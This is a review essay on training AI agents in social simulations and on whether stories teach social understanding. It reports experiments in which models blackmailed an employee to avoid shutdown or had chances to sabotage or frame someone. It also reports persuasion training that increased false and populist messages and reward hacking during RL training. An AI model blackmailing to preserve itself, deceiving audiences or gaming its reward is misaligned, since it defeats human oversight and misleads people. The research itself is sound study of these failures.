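Many of these experiments use an environment that Zhou, Zhu and colleagues presented in *SOTOPIA* (2023). In one of its scenarios, a man is selling an antique chair on his patio for $100, and another person is interested. Both players know this, but each has a goal hidden from the other. The buyer wants to pay $80, and the seller wants to get $90. They can't both fully succeed, but a sale at $85 may suit them better than no sale.

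Each player also has a character, with an occupation, a personality, moral values and a secret. GPT-4 wrote 40 characters and 90 scenarios, which the researchers checked and edited. Players cast as strangers see nothing of each other's profiles, while those cast as friends, relatives or romantic partners see everything except the secrets. Knowing the other player's profile can change the best approach. For example, someone who wants a partner to stop texting during video calls might appeal to good manners if the partner values conformity, or talk about hurt feelings if the partner is especially caring.

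The players take turns, each time choosing to speak, make a gesture, do something physical, do nothing or leave. The conversation ends when someone leaves or after 20 turns, and each player then receives seven scores.

| Dimension | Range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal completion** | 0 to 10 | How far the player achieved its private goal |
| **Believability** | 0 to 10 | Whether it behaved naturally and in character |
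| **Knowledge** | 0 to 10 | Whether it learned something new and important |
| **Secret** | −10 to 0 | Whether it kept its secret |
| **Relationship** | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship improved or suffered |
| **Social rules** | −10 to 0 | Whether it broke norms or laws |
| **Financial and material benefits** | −5 to 5 | What it gained or lost materially |

A buyer who gets the chair for $80 by threatening the seller would do well on the first dimension and badly on several others.

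To test whether GPT-4 could act as the judge, Zhou and colleagues had it score 200 conversations that crowd workers also scored. GPT-4 could best substitute for people in scoring goal completion, finances and relationships. The crowd workers agreed with each other only moderately, so there was no exact human standard to match. It also turned out to matter that the models in these conversations had not been trained on GPT-4's scores.

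### Training on the judge's scores

*SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) turned this test into a training loop with three steps. First, GPT-4 invents new scenarios and goals from keywords about social life. Next, agents role-play them, and GPT-4 scores how well each agent achieved its goal. Finally, the researchers keep the high-scoring examples and fine-tune the model to reproduce what the successful agent did. One round used 100 tasks with ten pairs of characters each, for a total of 1,000 conversations.

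The learner imitated a stronger model, GPT-4, using conversations between two GPT-4 agents, and imitated its own best attempts from conversations between two copies of itself. Mistral-7B, a small open model, improved most when it imitated GPT-4 first and then itself. Its average goal score on all 90 SOTOPIA tasks rose from 5.07 to 7.62, the same as GPT-4's.

The test tasks did not overlap with the training tasks, but they used the same 40 characters. The partner in every test was GPT-3.5, which had not taken part in the training conversations.

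People were less impressed than GPT-4. The researchers collected human ratings on 14 especially hard tasks.

| Goal completion on hard tasks | Rated by GPT-4 | Rated by people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained Mistral-7B** | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| **GPT-4** | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

The small model nearly matched GPT-4 in the judge's ratings but was still about a point behind in human ratings. The gap between the two kinds of rating grew as training raised the judge's scores. Selecting conversations by an imperfect score would be expected to have this effect, because the model learns from conversations the judge overrated as well as from good ones.

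Even so, the training improved more than the judge's scores. Human raters gave the trained model 2.05 points more than the original for believability, 1.91 more for its effect on relationships and 1.11 more for following social rules. The researchers had not used any of these three measures to select conversations.

Stable Alignment, a method Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, had already used a simulated society to teach language models social norms. Wang and colleagues describe it as the closest work to theirs, but it dealt with answers to single questions, so a model trained that way never has to recover from something it said in an earlier turn. The models in all of this early work are now far behind the best ones, but later experiments still have to deal with the judge's errors.

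### One model in every role

*One Model, All Roles*, from February 2026, replaces most of the imitation with reinforcement learning. A single model, Qwen2.5-7B, plays every participant in a SOTOPIA conversation, with a different character and goal in each prompt. All the participants speak at the same time and see each other's remarks on the next turn. At the end, GPT-5 scores each participant on the seven dimensions, and the combined score is that participant's reward.

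Assigning credit is difficult because the model receives only one reward, after several turns and hundreds of words. Standard reinforcement learning would treat the whole conversation as one long sequence and pass the reward back through every word, which makes training unstable. The training procedure instead learns to predict the final reward from the conversation so far. It first treats each turn as a single move and uses these predictions, together with the actual reward, to estimate how much better or worse than expected the conversation went from that turn on. It then treats that estimate as a small reward at the end of the turn and divides the credit among the turn's words. The procedure also discounts the final reward by 10% for each turn back from the last, so the first of five turns gets about 66% of it.

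In 100 test conversations with the original model, the trained model scored moderately higher on the SOTOPIA dimensions. It also did better than a model trained with SOTOPIA-RL, an earlier method that rewards individual utterances. The advantage was larger on five qualities that were not part of the reward, including empathy and willingness to compromise. The researchers had kept about 500 test examples out of training, but the trained model's partner in the tests was the model it had started from.

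GPT-5 supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, including those for the five additional qualities. In *SOTOPIA-π*, GPT-4 rated the trained models higher than human raters did, so it is hard to know how much of this improvement people would notice.

In one of the paper's examples, Alex wants fried chicken and Sam is trying to eat healthily. The trained model, playing Alex, proposes fried chicken tonight and promises a salad bar tomorrow. The researchers count this as a skilful use of commitment, and between people it might be. But the conversation ends before the next day, so the reward can't depend on whether Alex keeps the promise. Without the further rounds of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a model could learn to make promises without learning to keep them.

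The researchers also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on Werewolf, with a reward that depended on which side won. The wolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. Wolves who survived to the end had hidden their identity in 59% of cases, compared with 35% for wolves who were voted out earlier. This suggests that concealment helps a wolf survive, but it doesn't establish that training made the model better at concealment.

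Training also required several precautions against reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Even a terrible turn can receive credit if the conversation ends well. The problem is worse in Werewolf, where one side wins however badly everyone plays. The models repeated the game's instructions, mixed languages or produced other low-quality text.

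The researchers began with supervised fine-tuning on good examples, which for Werewolf came from expert human players. They then had GPT-5 check every turn and withhold positive credit from those that were unnatural or badly formed, and they stopped training when too many turns failed. Without these measures, training collapsed. The paper says that social intelligence can emerge without human supervision, but in Werewolf the model started from human examples.

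### When a good conversation ends in a bad plan

Experiments can rely less on the judge by using situations where a program can check the result. Kang, Wang and colleagues built 180 such everyday scenarios for *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026), including splitting a bill and finding a time to meet. In one, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with tomorrow's client pitch. She wants him to review a slide if she can attend and to present in her place if she can't. Only Maya knows whether she can attend, so a warm offer to take over may be the wrong response.

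Every scenario comes in two versions that differ in a single private fact, and no plan is right in both, so an agent that always makes the same offer fails in at least one. After the conversation, each player separately fills in a form describing what they agreed. A program checks that the two forms match and that the plan meets both players' private conditions. A judge model then checks that the conversation supports the plan, for example that neither player promised one thing and wrote down another. A conversation succeeds only if it passes both checks.

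Kang and colleagues tested 13 models and also had a judge rate the conversations on SOTOPIA's dimensions. Of the conversations that scored at least 8 out of 10 for goal completion, 36% failed. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash had almost the same average goal score, 9.61 and 9.54, but Luna succeeded in 52.1% of tests and Gemini in 82.5%. A reward based on goal ratings would barely distinguish these two models.

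The second check is there because agents can fill in a correct form after a confused conversation. In one test, two players needed the same table at different times, with four minutes between the two uses. An untrained agent wrongly said that the times overlapped, and its partner accepted this. Both still wrote down a workable plan, which the program approved. Between people, a mistake like that could easily cause trouble the next day.

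### Rewarding the turn that finds something out

Kang and colleagues then used these checks to train Qwen3-8B. The final reward is 0.8 for a workable plan plus 0.2 for a conversation that supports it. Their method divides this reward among the turns by running both versions of a scenario and asking the agent after each turn, outside the conversation, what plan it would record if the talk ended there.

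A plan that works in its own version gives the agent a running score of 0.25. Once the hidden fact has come out in both conversations, the agent gets another 0.10 if its plan works and the plan from the other version would not. In the reverse case, it loses 0.10. After each turn, the agent receives the change in the running score as its reward, and on the last turn it receives whatever remains of the final reward.

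Suppose Leo begins by planning to review the slide, then asks Maya whether she can attend, and both conversations end in complete success.

| | Leo's first turn | Turn that gets Maya's answer | Final turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Maya can attend** | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 1 |
| **Maya can't attend** | 0 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1 |

Asking gets credit in both versions, and more in the one where Leo's first guess was wrong. The method doesn't reward questions for their own sake, so an agent gains nothing by asking about what it already knows.

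This approach also provides some of the counterfactual payoffs missing from written records, since the program can check whether any other plan would have worked and whether the same plan would have worked if Maya's circumstances had been different.

Success rose from 49 to 68 of 240 tests (20.4% to 28.3%). Models trained with two standard reinforcement learning methods, using the same final reward and number of training conversations, succeeded in 60 and 63. An advantage of five or eight tests from a single training run could easily be luck. The improvement over the untrained model is more convincing, but most of it is in the part that a language model judges. The share of workable plans rose only from 49.6% to 52.9%, while the share of conversations that passed the judge's check rose from 25.8% to 35.4%. Two human experts agreed with that judge in 82% of the cases they reviewed.

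The benefits also varied by task. Success rose from 30% to 52.5% when buyers and sellers had to agree on a quantity, but stayed at 17.5% when people had to divide a cost or another fixed total.

The 60 test scenarios were new, but they came from the same six families as the training scenarios, and the partner was the same fixed model the agent had practised with. Two trained copies playing together succeeded 28.3% of the time, compared with about 22% for two untrained copies. Without further training, the agent also received the highest goal ratings of the methods compared on SOTOPIA, in both partner settings tested. This is evidence of transfer to another benchmark, although the ratings again come from a judge model, this time GPT-4o.

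Kang and colleagues separately trained agents on CaSiNo, a task in which two campers negotiate over supplies. The agreement rate rose from 36% to 64%, compared with 60% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Because the agents practised on this task, the result is better evidence about the training method than about how well a learned skill transfers to other tasks.

### Twelve more successes in eight scenarios

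*Social World Model for Lifelong Social Intelligence* (Luo, 2026) also ties the reward to progress that can be checked. An agent must coordinate several characters, for example to arrange a team lunch or settle a dispute over a birthday budget. The program records the setting, what the agent can observe, what the other characters seem to want, and what the agent does and says. It can then count how many parts of the task the agent completed.

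Training repeats a cycle in which the agent plays through some scenarios, the system turns the records into training examples, and the updated agent plays again. For each decision, the system also generates alternative actions and estimates how well they would have turned out. It trains choices and wording separately because an agent can do one well and the other badly. It discards examples whose scores are missing or come from indirect guesses.

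Qwen2.5-7B passed 17 of 45 test conversations (37.8%) before training and 29 (64.4%) afterwards. To pass, it had to complete at least half of the task and reach a minimum combined score for understanding, effective action and the other characters' satisfaction. Gemini 3 Flash, a much stronger model, passed 27.

Luo's results by difficulty make it possible to see where the extra passes came from.

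| Scenarios | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| **Two easiest** | 5 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| **Three intermediate** | 9 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| **Three hardest** | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

Ten of the twelve additional successes were in the two easiest scenarios, and there was no improvement in the hardest three. The samples are too small to show much about forgetting, though the paper reports that the trained model forgot nothing as harder tasks appeared. The trained model passed five of six easy conversations in every round, but the untrained model went from none to three of six over the same rounds without learning anything.

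Simpler training often made the agent worse. Fine-tuning on examples alone raised the pass rate to 48.9%, but ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 22.2%. Training on pairs of better and worse responses, another common method, reduced it to zero. Merging the training of choices and wording also reduced it to zero, as did loosening the filter on unreliable scores. A model that completes nothing has probably stopped producing usable responses, so these failures may be better evidence of how fragile the training was than of what social learning requires.

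The benchmark is meant for training and testing on the same data, so the main result is not good evidence that the agents would succeed in new scenarios. Luo also ran the agents on 45 scenarios from SOTOPIA and 45 from AgentSense, another social benchmark. Luo presents these runs as additional support rather than as a ranking, and bases the main claims on the eight scenarios above.

### A hundred agents living for ten years

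*Agentopia* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulates ten years in the lives of 100 agents, which allows time for effects that short conversations can't show, such as a broken promise damaging a friendship. The agents make plans, form relationships and pursue their own goals, and they receive a "life reward" designed to resemble human well-being. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the lives, or parts of lives, with the highest rewards, much as *SOTOPIA-π* kept the best conversations.

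A single run takes 567,000 calls to a language model. After training, 24.2% more peers respected the agents and 15.9% more liked them, according to *Agentopia*. The model also improved by 15.6% on CoSER Test, a separate role-playing benchmark, where its largest gain was 23.7%, in how human it seemed.

This shows transfer to another benchmark, but not necessarily transfer of cooperation, since a model can play a jealous rival convincingly by treating everyone badly. The agents' popularity is closer to a social result, though it depends on peers that are also language models. *A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine for Open-Ended Persona Growth* (2026) notes that the *Agentopia* researchers acknowledge this limit and the difficulty of matching a simulation's numerical rules to a real society.

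More simulated time also doesn't guarantee more varied experience. In *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU* (Luo, 2026), a different Luo tried a version with five agents and a much smaller model, without any training. In early trials, the agents' weekly reflections became word-for-word repetitions after three to five weeks, until Luo varied the questions. In later runs of about a year, 14% to 18% of the descriptions of what agents did alone were still exact duplicates. A larger model may well repeat itself less, but a simulated decade could contain far fewer distinct lessons than its length suggests.

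### Winning over a simulated audience

Sometimes the reward depends only on whether the audience likes the message. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for simulated audiences. The title refers to competition in which everyone gives up something valuable to win.

The model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or news story. GPT-4o mini played a simulated audience of twenty people with different personalities, who each chose the message they preferred. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the message that most of the audience chose. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments on both messages.

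The audience saw the messages but not the original product description, biography or article, so it had no direct way to tell whether a claim was true. Nor did anyone buy the product and later learn whether the claims about it were accurate. The models had instructions to remain truthful, but the reward did not enforce them.

The researchers tested the models on new products, candidates and stories, with the same kind of audience. They used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content and had people check its accuracy. The share of messages containing false claims changed as follows.

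| Task and model | Before training | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales, Qwen** | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| **Sales, Llama** | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| **Elections, Qwen** | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| **Elections, Llama** | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| **Social media, Qwen** | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| **Social media, Llama** | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

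Deception rose in most cases. The exception was Llama on social media, which became more popular and made fewer false claims. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where false posts rose by 188.6%, or about 31 more in every thousand. In one example, the trained model gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of the reported 78. Both models also used more populist language in election messages and encouraged harmful behaviour more often in social media posts.

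The paper's summary reports a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing alongside a 6.3% increase in sales. The 14.0% is a relative increase for Llama, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. The two figures come from different versions of the training. The model with the 14.0% rise won 55.9% of its contests against the untrained model, 5.9 percentage points above an even split.

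Real people responded to that model's pitches much as the simulated buyers had. When asked which of two descriptions would make them more likely to buy a product, they chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This is one of the clearest cases of a skill carrying over from simulated conversation partners to people, although the people only read the pitches and did not reply to them.

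The extra false claims appeared in too few pitches to explain most of that success, so the model must have become more persuasive mainly in other ways. A developer who checked every pitch against the product description and discarded the false ones would probably keep most of the extra sales, but would have no reason to filter the pitches this way based on the audience's choices alone.

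## Learning from stories and imagined scenarios, in people and in machines

Some psychologists think that reading fiction is practice for social life, even though a reader, unlike an agent in role-play, has no partner who responds and can't change what happens next. Stories about people are far more plentiful than good simulators of people, so it would be useful if machines could learn from stories too.

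### Fiction as a simulation

In *The Function of Fiction is the Abstraction and Simulation of Social Experience*, Mar and Oatley (2008) argue that fiction is a simulation in two senses. Readers experience thoughts and feelings that match the events, such as fear when a killer bursts through a door. A story is also a model of social life, much as a computer program can be a model of the weather. Forecasters understand what air pressure or humidity does by itself, but they need a simulation to work out what happens when such factors interact. Similarly, people want to be with someone they love and usually want to hit back at anyone who harms them. It is harder to predict what they will do when the person they love harms them, and a novel can work through that case in detail.

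Models also simplify. The equation for a swinging pendulum ignores the pendulum's colour and material, so it also applies to a car's suspension. Mar and Oatley expect stories to generalise for a similar reason. A plot keeps only what matters to the characters' goals, so a reader can recognise the same pattern elsewhere.

Mar later added, in *Evaluating whether stories can promote social cognition*, that a story's content probably matters at least as much as how the author tells it. A reader might therefore benefit from practice following characters' thoughts, from the story's information about people, or from both.

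The title of Oatley's article for a wider audience, *The mind's flight simulator* (2008), suggests a way to test the idea. A flight simulator is useful if trainees then fly real planes better, so if fiction works the same way, reading it should make people better at dealing with others.

### Do readers understand people better?

To estimate how much fiction someone has read, researchers often use the test described in *Is reading fiction associated with a higher mind-reading ability?*, in which people tick the authors they recognise on a list that also includes non-authors. They then compare the result with a measure of social ability, commonly the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which people see only the area around someone's eyes and choose the word that best describes that person's state of mind.

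Wimmer, Currie and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction*, combined 114 studies of lifetime reading and found an average correlation of 0.16 between reading fiction and various mental abilities. This means that differences in how much fiction people read account for less than 3% of the variation in those abilities. The correlation was strongest for verbal ability, so part of the apparent social benefit may come from being good with words.

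Results vary between studies. *Testing correlates of lifetime exposure to print fiction following a multi-method approach* (Wimmer, Currie and Friend, 2021) found no sign, among 150 students, that those who had read more fiction had better social or moral understanding. Even a reliable correlation would not show that reading fiction improves social understanding, since people who are good at understanding others may enjoy novels more.

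Experiments can settle the direction of causation. In 2013 Kidd and Castano reported that people who had just read a short passage of literary fiction did better on the eyes test than people who had read popular fiction or nonfiction. In *The Effect of Reading a Short Passage of Literary Fiction*, van Kuijk, Verkoeijen and colleagues examined the pattern of p-values behind this result and concluded that the evidence was weak. Three research groups tried to repeat the result with 792 people in *Does reading a single passage of literary fiction really improve theory of mind?* (Panero and colleagues, 2016), and found no significant advantage for literary fiction over popular fiction, nonfiction or reading nothing. People who recognised more authors still scored higher, whatever they had read that day.

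Pooling many experiments does reveal a small effect. Dodell-Feder and Tamir (2018) combined 14 studies and found that reading fiction improved social understanding by about 0.15 standard deviations. Wimmer and colleagues found almost the same effect, 0.14, across 70 experiments and a wider range of abilities. With an effect of that size, the average person who has read fiction scores higher than about 56% of those who haven't, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The advantage over people who read nonfiction was smaller, at 0.10.

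The newest analysis, *Empathy and perspective-taking in literary fiction* (Chang, 2026), reports a larger overall effect of 0.23. But it covers only 12 studies, mixes experiments with correlational work, and leaves out unpublished results, which are often weaker. Its range of uncertainty, 0.11 to 0.35, also includes the lower estimate, so the larger analysis seems a better guide.

These effects concern understanding people, which is not the same as treating them well. In the experiments that Wimmer and colleagues combined, fiction reliably improved only empathy and the ability to infer what others think, with no clear effect on moral judgement or attitudes to other groups. However, Mar and Oatley describe a 1978 experiment in which a single 15-minute story with Black characters reduced prejudice among white children. The story worked better than having them do a task with Black children,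 and its effect lasted at least four months.

### Fifteen hours of reading

Lenhart and Richter (2022) mention the idea of fiction as a "training camp" for social understanding but question whether one story is enough to train anything. A more natural explanation for an immediate benefit is priming, in which the story leads readers to pay more attention to people. If priming is the only effect, the benefit should fade, and reading more should not increase it much.

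Dodell-Feder, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Fiction Reading on Social Outcomes*, tested a longer course of reading. They randomly assigned young adults to read fiction, to read nonfiction on subjects such as natural science, or to stop reading for pleasure. They asked both reading groups to read for 45 minutes a day, five days a week, for four weeks (15 hours in total).

The 210 people with complete results took tests of empathy, social functioning and the ability to understand others' minds. Fiction readers did no better than either of the other groups on any test. Nonfiction readers, however, showed more empathy than those who had given up reading. Natural science texts offer little practice in social situations, so something else must explain that difference.

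The trial is good evidence against a large benefit but can't rule out a small one. A simple comparison would need about 800 people in each group to have a four in five chance of detecting an effect of 0.14, and this study had about 70. The researchers also planned a test of actual helping, but they lost the data for more than a third of the participants and left the test out. The trial covered only a month of reading, and reading novels over a lifetime may still have a benefit.

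### What a human reader brings

None of this transfers easily to machines, because human readers already have social experience to connect a story to. In Mar and Oatley's theory, stories leave a great deal out, and readers fill the gaps from their own memories. In one experiment, people read about a gay man attending a fraternity reunion. Those who had gay friends or relatives, or knew fraternities from experience, became more absorbed in the story than other readers.

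A language model can connect a story only to other text and to whatever it has learned in training since. The story also leaves out most of the payoffs that other choices would have produced. But the comparison with people could underestimate machines. A developer can permanently change a model's weights by training it on thousands of stories, while a student in an experiment reads one passage before a test. Reading that passage is more like putting a story in a model's prompt, where it affects only the current conversation.

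Human readers and language models both seem prone to learning false things from fiction. Wimmer and colleagues cite experiments in which people picked up false information from fiction, even though they knew novelists make things up. They also mention that readers may apply rules to real life that hold only in a fictional world. Language models are trained on a lot of science fiction about artificial intelligence, much of it about machines that turn on their makers.

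### From a trip to the pharmacy to a reward

Early work used stories to define what an agent should be rewarded for. *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, a 2016 paper by Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, gives the example of a robot that has to fetch a prescription medicine. If the robot were rewarded only for bringing it home quickly, its best plan would be to steal the medicine. In the paper's method, people write short accounts of an ordinary trip to the pharmacy, and a program combines these into a map of which events can follow which. The agent is rewarded for steps that fit the map, such as waiting in line, and penalized for steps that don't.

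This is practical because almost anyone can describe going to a pharmacy, even though few people could list every rule of behaviour in one. It also limits what the agent learns to the activities in the stories. If the robot came across an injured person on the way, a map of pharmacy visits would give it no reason to stop.

### Teaching a model to give advice

Language models don't need a separate map for each activity, so developers can train them directly on the text. The most informative experiments so far come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude from behaving badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model is working through a company's emails when it discovers that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless he called off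 the shutdown. Two other tests gave the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

Most of Claude's earlier safety training consisted of ordinary chats, in which the model answered questions and did not act by itself. Kutasov and colleagues think that in an unfamiliar situation the model relied on what it had learned from its original training text, treating the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continuing it the way stories about AI often go. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

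To remedy this, the researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and fine-tuned Claude on responses that resisted the temptation. They also tried training it on responses that explained the ethical reasons for resisting. They generated these with added instructions about honesty, rules and uncertainty, which they removed before training.

In their third approach, the user faces the difficult choice and asks the model for advice. The user could get what they want by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the model helps them think it through. The model doesn't have to act, and nobody is threatening to shut it down. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over the three tests. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one.

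| What the model trained on | Amount of text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| **No extra training** | – | 22% |
| **Similar dilemmas, good behaviour** | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| **Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons** | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| **The same, with more examples** | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| **Advice to users** | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of similar dilemmas, with about 1/28 as much text. It also produced the best overall score on a separate automated audit for misconduct in a wider range of situations, where training on similar dilemmas had not reduced misconduct. A developer who looked only at the original tests would have thought that both methods had solved the problem.

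Anthropic had already seen a similar pattern in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas similar to the test and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

This improvement came mostly from the content of the advice rather than its format. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote every answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped that step, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. A large collection of mediocre advice might therefore have achieved very little.

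### Stories about well-behaved machines

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the model's predictions about how an AI behaves. They took a model trained only to predict text and trained it further on new documents that either discussed Claude's constitution or told stories about AIs that follow it. They then fine-tuned it on ordinary conversations so that it could work as an assistant.

Fourteen million tokens of stories alone reduced misconduct, even though the stories were unrelated to blackmail or the other tests. A larger collection that combined the documents with stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3, compared with the documents alone. Many of these stories were about everyday difficulties, such as an awkward conversation with a user, and described how the AI set boundaries or dealt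 with criticism of itself.

Mar and Oatley's theory suggests that narrated thoughts are important because they show why a character acts as it does. Kutasov and colleagues wrote the stories with that in mind, but they say any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked. Comparing their stories with ones that showed the same actions but left out the thoughts would help settle this.

The researchers also took several versions of a smaller model through reinforcement learning aimed at making it harmless. The versions that had first trained on the constitution kept their advantage and continued to improve.

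This result is more impressive than anything in the research on human readers, and it is evidence that text can teach a model how to behave in situations it hasn't met. But the dilemmas are easier than most social problems in that the right choice is clear. The model only has to recognise that blackmail is wrong and refuse. In a negotiation, decent people can disagree about how much to ask for, and the right amount may depend on what the other side does next. Nobody in these tests adapts to the model over many rounds or tries to take advantage of its good behaviour.

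Kutasov and colleagues say such training can't replace good reinforcement learning, and they don't believe it would make a model less likely to learn reward hacking in training that encourages it. The methods may also become less effective as models become more capable. The researchers acknowledge that they tested a limited set of situations and don't fully understand why the methods work.

### A bedtime story in the prompt

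Developers can also give a model a story in the prompt, without any training. Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Stories*, tried this with a public goods game like Madmoun and Lahlou's, but without punishment. Four copies of Llama 3.1 70B played five rounds. Each player received 10 tokens (here, units of money) per round, and the program multiplied the shared pot by 1.5. Each contributed token therefore returned 0.375 tokens to its contributor and increased the group's total by half a token.

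Before the game, agents read a summary of a story and a statement that their mother had read it to them every night and that it influenced their behaviour. Eight of the stories were about cooperation. For comparison, some agents received one of two nonsense stories, an instruction to maximise their own reward, or no story.

The researchers ran 100 games for each story, with all four players reading the same one. They then repeated the experiment with a player who never contributed, and finally gave each player a story at random. The table shows selected results. The first two columns give the share of tokens that players contributed, excluding the player who never contributed.

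| Story | Same story for all | Same story, one player gives nothing | Earnings in mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximise your own reward** | 48% | 50% | 90.9 |
| **No story** | 55% | 49% | 73.8 |
| **Nonsense story about a carrot** | 66% | 60% | 70.7 |
| **Nonsense story about a plumber** | 72% | 60% | 68.4 |
| **The *Odyssey*** | 71% | 55% | 68.2 |
| **"Turnip"** | 95% | 66% | 65.2 |
| **"Old Man and Sons"** | 96% | 61% | 63.6 |

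Stories about cooperation clearly made a difference when all the agents had the same one, but it is less clear that the agents learned anything from the plots. Both nonsense stories raised contributions well above the no-story level, and the one about the plumber did as well as the *Odyssey*. Großmann and colleagues point out that the cooperative stories contain many words about teamwork, which may be enough to shift a model's behaviour. Telling an agent that a story influences its behaviour also comes close to telling it to follow the story's message.

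People respond to wording as well. *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) describes laboratory experiments in which people contributed more to a public goods game when it was called the "Teamwork Game" and less when it was called the "Taxation Game". The higher contributions don't show that the first group learned to cooperate from the name.

In groups of 32, a contributed token returns less than 0.05 tokens to the player who gives it, so free-riding is much more tempting than in groups of four. Yet agents with the turnip story contributed 98%, slightly more than in the small groups. They don't seem to have given much weight to what they stood to lose, but they did respond to what others did, since contributions fell sharply when one player gave nothing.

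The agents that did best in the first experiment did worst in mixed groups. There, agents told to maximise their own reward earned 90.9 tokens over the five rounds, while those with the most cooperative stories earned about 64 or 65. This was almost inevitable, because all players in a group receive the same share of the pot, so whoever keeps more tokens always finishes ahead.

Giving agents different stories seems to have changed who benefited from cooperation much more than how much they cooperated, although Großmann and colleagues conclude that it reduces collaboration. In their game, a player earns 50 tokens on average if nobody contributes and 75 if everybody contributes everything. Players in the mixed groups earned an average of about 69.4 tokens across all 12 conditions. If each story came up about equally often, they contributed around 77% of their tokens, compared with an average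 of 78% in groups that shared a story.

The mixed groups also contained agents given nonsense, an instruction to be selfish, or no story. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when agents have different stories that all favour cooperation, which is closer to the situation of people from different cultures. The researchers leave that test to future work.

### Learning from conversations that never happened

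A language model can write thousands of versions of the same encounter, with different people and endings, whereas a story has a fixed plot. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) used such variations in *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations* to train agents to explain an idea to someone whose background they didn't know and to recommend a holiday activity to a customer. Doing either task well requires asking questions, but the models of the time tended to guess straight away.

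The method needs only a description of the task and has four steps.

1. A language model, GPT-3.5, invents personas for the people the agent might meet. One holidaymaker may be on a tight budget and another may be unable to make up their mind.
2. The same model writes whole conversations between an agent and one of these people. The prompt specifies in advance whether the agent will succeed or fail.
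3. The model revises the conversations. In the first drafts, customers often announced their preferences before anyone had asked, which would teach the agent nothing about finding them out. In the revised versions, this information comes out gradually.
4. A much smaller model, GPT-2, learns from the finished conversations by offline reinforcement learning, which means that it learns from a fixed set of examples and doesn't talk to anyone during training.

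In the last step, the training procedure estimates how valuable each possible continuation is, given the conversation so far. The agent then chooses its words with probability proportional to

original probability × e^(β × estimated value)

where β determines how strongly the estimates affect the choice. To see what this does, treat a whole reply as one choice. Suppose the original model would make a recommendation 80% of the time and ask a question 20% of the time. If the chance of eventual success is 0.4 after a recommendation and 0.8 after a question, and β is 4, the agent will ask the question about 55% of the time.

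Reinforcement learning on imagined conversations can produce behaviour that no single example contains. Suppose a customer in one conversation complains about the price, the agent ignores it, and the sale falls through. In another, a customer mentions a small budget at the start, and the agent succeeds by suggesting something cheap. A model trained to copy only the successful conversations has no example of an agent recovering from a complaint. Reinforcement learning can combine the two examples, so that the agent responds to the complaint by suggesting something cheaper, because a complaint about the price leaves it in much the same position as an early mention of the budget.

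Twelve people then talked to the trained agent and to GPT-3.5, which had instructions to find out about the user first. They rated both from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which.

| | Teaching: GPT-3.5 | Teaching: trained agent | Travel: GPT-3.5 | Travel: trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Did the task well** | 3.4 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| **Sounded natural** | 2.3 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| **Asked useful questions** | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
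| **Overall satisfaction** | 2.4 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

The small agent did better than GPT-3.5 on every measure, even though the larger model had written all its training examples. GPT-3.5 tended to send a long questionnaire, while the trained agent asked one easy question at a time. GPT-3.5 could evidently draw on enough knowledge of such conversations to write useful ones, but it didn't use that knowledge well when it took part. This supports the argument that practice helps put existing knowledge to use.

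A test with 50 simulated customers, also played by GPT-3.5, gave a more mixed result. The trained agent's first recommendation was right 44% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. But both usually made a successful recommendation eventually, with success rates of 86% and 82%, a difference of two customers. Hong and colleagues explain that the simulated customers said what they liked too readily, whereas real people are often vague or don't know what they like.

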